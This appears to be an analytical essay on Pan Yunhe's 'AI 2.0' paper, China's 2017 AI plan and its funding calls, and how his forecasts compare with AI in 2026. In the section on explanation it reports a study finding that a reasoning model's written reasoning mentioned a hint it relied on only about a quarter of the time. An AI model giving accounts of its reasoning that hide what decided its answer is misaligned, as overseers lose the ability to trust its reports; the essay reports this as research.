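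Foreign analysts continued for a while to use "AI 2.0" for the technologies in the Plan. In 2023 the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, began to use the term for large models that learn from vast amounts of mostly unlabelled data and can then do many different jobs. He used "AI 1.0" for earlier deep learning, in which developers usually trained a separate model for each task. AlphaGo, Pan's leading example of AI 2.0, would be AI 1.0 by Lee's definition. Lee's term has no real connection with Pan's, and Chinese articles about "AI 2.0" published after 2023 are more likely to use it in Lee's sense.

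### The five directions in the funding calls

The megaproject best shows whether the directions had practical effect, because the Ministry of Science and Technology had to turn them into tasks with budgets. It did this through calls for applications, beginning with the *2018 Project Application Guide* (2018) and continuing with the *2020 Project Application Guide* (2020), the *2021 Project Application Guide* (2021) and the *2022 Project Application Guide* (2022).

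| Call | Tasks | Planned central funds | Headings for the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16 | 870 million yuan | Basic theory; key technologies; sensors and chips |
| 2020 | 22 | 560 million yuan | Basic theory; key technologies; sensors and chips; economic and social applications |
| 2021 | 21 | 534 million yuan | Basic theory; hardware and software; economic and social applications; social governance |
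| 2022 | 16 | 472 million yuan | Basic theory; AI combined with science; key technologies; hardware and software; applications |

In all four guides, the ministry states the megaproject's overall aim in nearly the same sentence, which always includes the five directions. By 2022 officials had cut a phrase about first running level with the leaders and then running ahead, but they kept the directions. In each guide, the ministry grouped tasks by how close they were to use, from theory to application, rather than under the five directions, and added separate headings for subjects it wanted to push, such as chips.

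Early on, the directions still shaped individual tasks. In a draft of the 2018 guide circulated for comment, ten of the seventeen tasks clearly belong to one of the directions, and several are named after them, such as "cross-media causal inference" and "human-in-the-loop hybrid-augmented intelligence". One task, closely in line with Pan's thinking, is to find out how a large crowd's separate contributions add up to intelligent results and to design incentives that encourage this.

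The connection was much looser by 2020. Only one of that year's 22 titles, on "hybrid-augmented" online education, contains the name of a direction. Another task, on groups of at least 100 unmanned vehicles or other machines that coordinate with each other, clearly belongs with autonomous systems. But the ministry also wanted software to mark handwritten exam papers, translate between Chinese and languages such as Kazakh and Thai, and detect risks in financial transactions as they happen. In 2021 it asked for a chip to train large neural networks, AI tools to help design other chips, and systems to trace and predict epidemics. It made those requests in response to China's dependence on foreign chips and the Covid-19 pandemic, and the 2016 scheme had little influence on them.

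An official could still classify most of these tasks under the five directions. Exam marking combines images with text, so it might count as cross-media intelligence, and the financial system might count as big-data-based intelligence. This flexibility probably helps explain why the list lasted. The list never excluded a new priority, so it can have had little influence on which projects received money.

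Companies and local governments also had a say, because the ministry expected applicants to bring their own funds. In 2018 a project on key technologies had to match state money one for one. By 2020 the minimum for key technologies and applications was two yuan from elsewhere for each yuan from the central government. A technically good proposal that interested no company or city would have struggled to meet this condition.

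Planned funding across the megaproject's four calls totalled 2.44 billion yuan, or roughly $370 million, which was modest for a megaproject. In June 2017 the city of Tianjin alone had announced a $5 billion fund for the AI industry, according to Ding. Such city funds often spend less than they promise, and they invest in companies, whereas the megaproject paid for research. Even so, the gap is so wide that the programme closest to Pan's proposal accounted for only a small part of the public money China set aside for AI.

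### Pan's advisory posts

Pan kept a formal role after the Plan came out. In November 2017 the science ministry held a meeting to launch the Plan and set up an office to promote it, in which at least fifteen government and military bodies took part. The ministry also announced a strategic advisory committee headed by Pan. The committee was to advise the government on research plans and projects involving AI, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. Most of its 27 members were academics, but five came from companies including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

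In 2018 Pan became head of a similar expert group at the education ministry. By January 2019 he was also deputy director of Shanghai's AI advisory committee, according to SHEITC's *The Expert Meeting on Strategic Consultation of Artificial Intelligence in Shanghai* (2019). The committee's director was Xu Kuangdi, who had been president of the CAE when Pan was its executive vice-president. These posts gave Pan regular access to officials who ran AI programmes, though advisers of this kind control no budget. The funding calls drifted away from his directions while he held the most senior of these posts.

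A clearer trace of Pan's own wording appears in a white paper on AI standardisation that a state standards institute published in January 2018. Its introduction describes the shift in AI's goals, away from simulation and toward hybrid, crowd and larger systems, in the same order and almost the same terms as Pan's paper. The passage has no counterpart in the 2017 Plan, so it must have come from Pan or his group at the academy. It also seems to have been copied in a hurry, because where Pan wrote of using a computer to simulate "human intelligence", the white paper has "artificial intelligence", which makes no sense.

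### Why China made a plan in 2017

China might have produced an AI plan even without Pan. AlphaGo is the most popular alternative explanation. Two professors who advised on the Plan called the program's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials, in remarks that Ding repeats. The timing fits, since approval for the drafting came within about four months. Others also saw an opportunity. *Suggestions on Developing China's AI Technology and Industry* (2016), an article in a Chinese science journal, began with the same match and made its own proposals. AlphaGo probably explains the urgency, but not why the Plan gave so much space to crowds and cross-media data, which had little to do with Go.

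American policy is less likely to have prompted the Plan, because the Obama administration published its main reports on AI in October and December 2016, after Chinese leaders had approved the drafting. The reports could still have made the Plan more ambitious. Its drafters wrote that the major developed countries were treating AI as a national strategy, and Ding finds that Chinese policymakers used American strategy in particular as a reference point.

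The first proposal for a national programme arguably came from Baidu, whose chief executive, Robin Li, proposed a "China Brain" programme to a national political advisory body in 2015. He wanted heavy state investment in AI, welcomed military funding, and asked the government to support companies that built open platforms. Kania notes that the eventual plan resembles his proposal, "coincidentally (or perhaps not)". The resemblance is strongest in how the government carried out the Plan. In late 2017 it made leading companies responsible for open platforms, assigning self-driving vehicles to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. Li's proposal has much less in common with the Plan's research chapter, which contains the five directions.

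The official explanation is broader than any of these. Wang Zhigang of the science ministry told Xinhua, the state news agency, that the Plan carried out China's strategy of innovation-driven development. The same could be said of nearly any Chinese science plan, and it does not explain why this one came from the science ministry.

Rivalry between ministries explains that better. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) argue that a "waning" science ministry drove the Plan to stay relevant. They note that the Plan ties AI to almost every other science programme and places the office in charge inside the ministry. They also compare its goals to a list for Santa Claus, and suspect that the drafters included some passages only to keep other agencies happy. Earlier events fit this account. In April 2016 the state planning commission had joined the industry and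 finance ministries in a robotics plan, and in May it had led a three-year AI programme with the science ministry as one of several partners. The science ministry needed an AI programme of its own, and Pan's group at the academy could supply one, with research directions and a list of experts.

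## The paper's expectations against AI in 2026

Pan gave a date for only one of his forecasts. The others are about which kinds of AI would become important and how researchers would build them, so they can be partly right.

### General intelligence within sixty years

Pan thought machines might surpass people in specialised fields, but he thought that surpassing them in general intelligence was "unlikely to occur in the next 60 years", or before 2076. He did not define general intelligence or give a probability.

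This was a slightly cautious view in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. Respondents from Asia expected this in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74, so Pan's view was well within the range of expert opinion.

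AI has since reached the top of several intellectual fields. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that one of their models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A year earlier DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the final of the leading university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). By 2026 models were also solving open research problems in mathematics and finishing software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Mathematics and programming might still count as specialised fields, but specialised ability is much harder to separate from general ability than it was when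 Pan wrote. AlphaGo could only play Go, while a current model can do mathematics, write programs, translate a letter and discuss a medical scan.

Many forecasts now have far shorter timelines than Pan's. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives at least an even chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, which is a lower bar than surpassing them. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie told a Beijing conference in June 2026 that machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence by 2050, according to Zhidongxi's *BAAI Conference Unveils One Brain, Three Large Models and Four Agents* (2026). Even Zheng Nanning, who wrote in a 2017 survey of hybrid intelligence that machines could never completely replace people, now expects general AI. In Song and Chen's *WAIC 2025* (2025), Zheng describes a coming stage in which people set the goals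 and machines perceive and understand the world much as people do.

Some Chinese researchers are more doubtful. Li Guojie, a member of the CAE, thinks the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is unlikely to produce true general intelligence by itself, according to 21st Century Business Herald's *Academician Li Guojie on Three Core Questions in AI* (2026). But he is objecting to one design, and researchers may well find others in the fifty years Pan's forecast has left. The forecast now looks more likely to fail than to hold, although it has not failed yet, and because it says only "unlikely", machines getting there early would not strictly disprove it.

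### Sight, sound and text together

Pan expected AI to learn and reason across images, sound and text instead of treating them as separate problems. Most leading models now work with several of these media. One Chinese example is Emu3.5, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its developers split text, images and video into small units called tokens and trained a single network to predict the next token, whichever medium it came from.

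Pan was less successful in predicting the method. He thought that "semantics", meaning explicit descriptions of what things mean, would connect the media. Researchers later connected images and text without anyone writing such descriptions, as in OpenAI's CLIP, an influential model from 2021. OpenAI collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, then trained one network on the images and another on the text. Training moved the two networks' outputs closer together for matching pairs and further apart for mismatched ones.

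Pan deserves some credit, because his 2008 method assumed that a picture and a sound in the same document share a meaning. CLIP's developers relied on the same kind of clue on a far larger scale. Pan seems to have underestimated how well this would work without a separate model of meaning.

Reasoning about the physical world is still weak. Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's president, points out that a video generator will show pigs flying beside an aeroplane because its training data included many science-fiction films. In DoNews's *The Next Battle for Large Models Is Not on the Screen* (2026), he says models still lack a person's ordinary understanding of what happens when a coffee cup slips off a table, and he expects this to take at least several more years. Machines now "see and hear better", as Pan hoped, but the inference across media he also hoped for has been achieved mainly on screens. The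 general forecast was also fairly safe, since software could already write descriptions of videos in 2016.

### Knowledge, generality and explanation

Pan hoped that machine learning would combine data with explicit knowledge and become more general and easier to explain. It has become far more general, mostly through larger networks and broader data. Developers of language models did not need to write down logical rules for each subject, although the 2017 survey Pan co-wrote had suggested doing so.

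Progress on explanation has been slower. In September 2025, John Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford University, still called it a key challenge for medical diagnosis and similar uses, according to TMTPOST's *The Explicability of AI Models is a Key Challenge in High-Impact Fields* (2025). Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which resembles the explanation Pan wanted, but the written steps can leave out what decided the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested this by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

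Mathematicians can get around this problem with Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. They can then trust a proof without understanding how the model found it. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from that year's Mathematical Olympiad and wrote its proofs in Lean. Diffie wants something similar for software, with people stating exactly what a program must do and AI helping to prove that the program does it. Lean's rules are knowledge that people wrote down, and the model's skill comes from data, so the two together are fairly close to what Pan had in mind. But a hospital or a city has no complete set of rules to check a model's answers against.

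Pan has revised his proposals twice, and both times he kept explicit knowledge central. In *Multiple Knowledge Representation of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he suggests combining three ways of storing knowledge. For cats, a knowledge graph (a network of labelled facts) would record that cats belong to the same family as tigers and leopards. "Visual knowledge" would be a three-dimensional model of a cat's shape and movements. A neural network would learn to recognise cats from photographs. Because the graph lists tigers as relatives, a program could adjust the cat model to make a tiger, generate pictures of it, and train the network with very few real photographs.

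The 2020 scheme is ingenious, and engineers do train robots and driverless cars partly on simulated scenes. But Pan put language on the symbolic side, with the knowledge graph, and used neural networks to classify images, video and sound. The scheme does not account for a model like GPT-3, a neural network OpenAI released that same year, which had learned to write fluent text by predicting the next word.

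The second revision, *Knowledge-Empowered, Collaborative, and Co-Evolving AI Models* (2024), came after ChatGPT and accepts language models. Pan is one of its two corresponding authors. Wu, Shen and colleagues list the models' faults as outdated information, invented facts, high cost and opaque reasoning. One remedy they review is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model with the question. Developers can then update the documents without retraining the model. They also want large general models to work with smaller specialised ones. In the Chinese version, they predict that systems enriched with expert knowledge will eventually surpass today's general-purpose models.

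Pan went further in September 2025, according to GMT8 Press's *Pan Yunhe, former Executive Vice President of the Chinese Academy of Engineering* (2025), a short newswire item. He said specialised large models were becoming more important and that developers should train them on professional and textbook-quality data to reduce "hallucination", the confident invention of false statements. He also suggested building specialised models first and then training them together into a general one, because people become specialists before they become generalists.

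Hallucination was a real problem at the time. *Beware of AI Talking Nonsense*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, tested 37 Chinese and American models at the University of Hong Kong. The models were better at sticking to the material and instructions they were given than at getting facts right about the world. But the two modes of GPT-5, a general model, ranked first and second, which counts against the view that accuracy requires specialisation. Pan's analogy is also doubtful, because children learn to talk and pick up common sense long before they learn a profession. Most developers of language models also do broad training before specialised training.

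### Driverless vehicles and humanoid robots

Pan advised China to automate vehicles and machinery rather than imitate living bodies, and for vehicles this was good advice. Baidu reported that its Apollo Go taxi service gave 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025. In mining, a Changsha company runs what China Daily's *'AI Plus' reshapes production paradigms* (2026) describes as the world's largest fleet of driverless trucks, which move material 4 per cent more efficiently than trucks with drivers. That gain is small, but the trucks also keep people out of a dangerous workplace.

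His pessimism about legged robots has held up less well. His main example of a failed design was a four-legged military "mule". Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, estimate that the Chinese company Unitree's volumes for 2025 were 30,000 to 40,000 four-legged robots, 5,000 to 10,000 full humanoids, and a similar number of humanoids without legs. More than 200 robotics firms exhibited at the Shanghai conference they cover, and participants expected many of the firms to merge or close within two years.

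Production figures don't show how much useful work the robots do, and Graylin advises judging Chinese robotics by progress in software. He says China's hardware is strong and the limits are in training robots and getting them to handle objects. About 80 per cent of Unitree's assembly work is still manual. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman, hopes robots will match people in everyday work within two or three years. But he says in Zhidongxi's *A 70-Minute Conversation with Huang Tiejun* (2026) that they first need a better grasp of physical common sense and better control of their energy use.

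Driverless vehicles still do more paid, practical work than lifelike robots, as Pan expected. But lifelike robots are no longer the dead end he described, and his own academy, the Chinese Academy of Engineering, seems to agree. In July 2025 it named 12 AI "hotspots" connected with daily life, including unmanned systems and "embodied intelligence" (AI that acts through a physical body, such as a robot's), according to Xinhua's *Chinese Academy of Engineering unveils list of key emerging AI technologies* (2025).

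### People and machines together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a good test of Pan's formula for hybrid intelligence, "1 + 1 > 2". It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

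In these experiments, adding the AI usually helped when people alone were better than the AI. Adding a person usually hurt when the AI was better, because people did not know when to trust it and overruled it when it was right. Combinations also did better at creating things, such as texts or images, than at making decisions. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of them involved much weaker systems than those of 2026. If the pattern still holds, better AI makes Pan's formula less likely to come true, because people are the stronger partner in fewer tasks.

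Cui and Yasseri (2024) are more hopeful in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*. They argue that people and AI have complementary abilities, and cite research in which people used their knowledge of the context to correct an AI's decision. But they review selected studies rather than pooling every result. Some of their evidence also compares mixed teams only with all-human teams, which a mixed team could outperform even if its human members contributed nothing.

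Research may be a better case for Pan. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system for discovering algorithms. Its users define a problem and write a program that scores the answers, while language models propose and revise the code. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. Licklider had expected people to form the hypotheses, but here AlphaEvolve did. People may still be better at choosing the problem. Luo Fuli, who leads language-model development at Xiaomi, says models still trail top researchers mainly in asking valuable questions, and that this gap is shrinking, according to National Business Daily's *The Lead Changes Again at the BAAI Conference* (2026).

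Crowd intelligence has developed in a way Pan did not describe. Wikipedia and the question-and-answer sites he admired became training data, and many people now put their questions to a model trained on them. This may weaken the crowd by drawing people away from these sites. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, found that activity on the programmers' site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites where people had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Researchers have also begun to build crowds of models. Wu and colleagues describe groups of models that divide up a task, check one another's results and learn from one another. This is close to Pan's "problem-solving ecosystem", except that models replace most of the people.

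### Language models, computing power and safety

The largest omission in Pan's paper is language models. He mentions Microsoft's chatbot Xiaobing and Baidu's machine translation, but only as signs of commercial interest, and none of his five directions is about language. One of the five, big-data-based intelligence, is broad enough to include them, but a reader in 2016 is unlikely to have guessed that predicting text would lead to programs that write software and prove theorems.

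Pan deserves little blame for this. Google researchers published the Transformer design in June 2017, six months after his paper, and few people foresaw what it would make possible. The success of models trained on text from the internet supports Pan's broader view that a richer information environment would change AI.

Computing power is a more serious omission, as Pan gave hardware only a supporting role. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. With a large enough model and enough data, each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by about 11 per cent. This made access to chips one of the main limits on progress. There were signs of chips' importance before Pan published. In May 2016 Google revealed that AlphaGo had run on custom-built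 chips when it beat Lee Sedol.

American export controls have made this limit more severe for China than for most countries. People in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading ones. Chinese companies still train their best models largely on Nvidia hardware, which they access through partners abroad. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting up to 8,192 of its chips into one system. That helps with training but does much less to lower the cost of running a finished model.

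On safety, Pan reports two of Stephen Hawking's warnings, that AI "could spell the end of the human race" and that computers would overtake people within a century. His only response, at the end of the paper, is a suggestion that scientists and think tanks in different countries cooperate on the "appropriate development" of AI. Hardly anything in the five directions is about keeping AI systems under control, although Pan wants order and safety on crowd platforms. His sixty-year forecast may explain this, since there is little reason to make controlling general machine intelligence a research priority if it is that far away, but the omission matters more if the forecast is wrong.

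The best defence of the paper is that it was a short research agenda for China, written in 2016, and never claimed to cover everything. This largely excuses its gaps on language models, but only partly excuses those on hardware and safety, which the 2017 Plan covered just seven months later. In June 2016, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley had already published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out practical questions such as how to stop a system from finding harmful shortcuts to its goal.

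Safety is still a fairly low priority in many Chinese laboratories. Graylin found that they generally treat it as compliance with government rules, and that regulators worry mostly about information security and political content. The laboratories pay little attention to loss of human control, though some specialised institutions have begun to study it. Pan's idea of international cooperation still has supporters. Several people Graylin spoke to, without being asked, supported an international standard for safety evaluation like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

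### "AI Plus"

In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The targets are more than 70 per cent adoption of intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The policy continues Pan's emphasis on social demand, but its targets are for how widely people use AI, while his paper was mainly about what researchers should study.

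Supporters give practical examples, much like Pan's. Chen Xiaohong, a member of the CAE, told China Daily about a pharmaceutical company in Hunan that used AI to cut its monthly production scheduling from three days to under half an hour, and raised output by 33 per cent. But Chen also called for work on advanced chips, basic algorithms, legal and ethical rules, and protection against risks. Li Guojie now names trustworthy AI and a complete domestic supply of computing power as China's main tasks, and Pan's paper gave little space to either.
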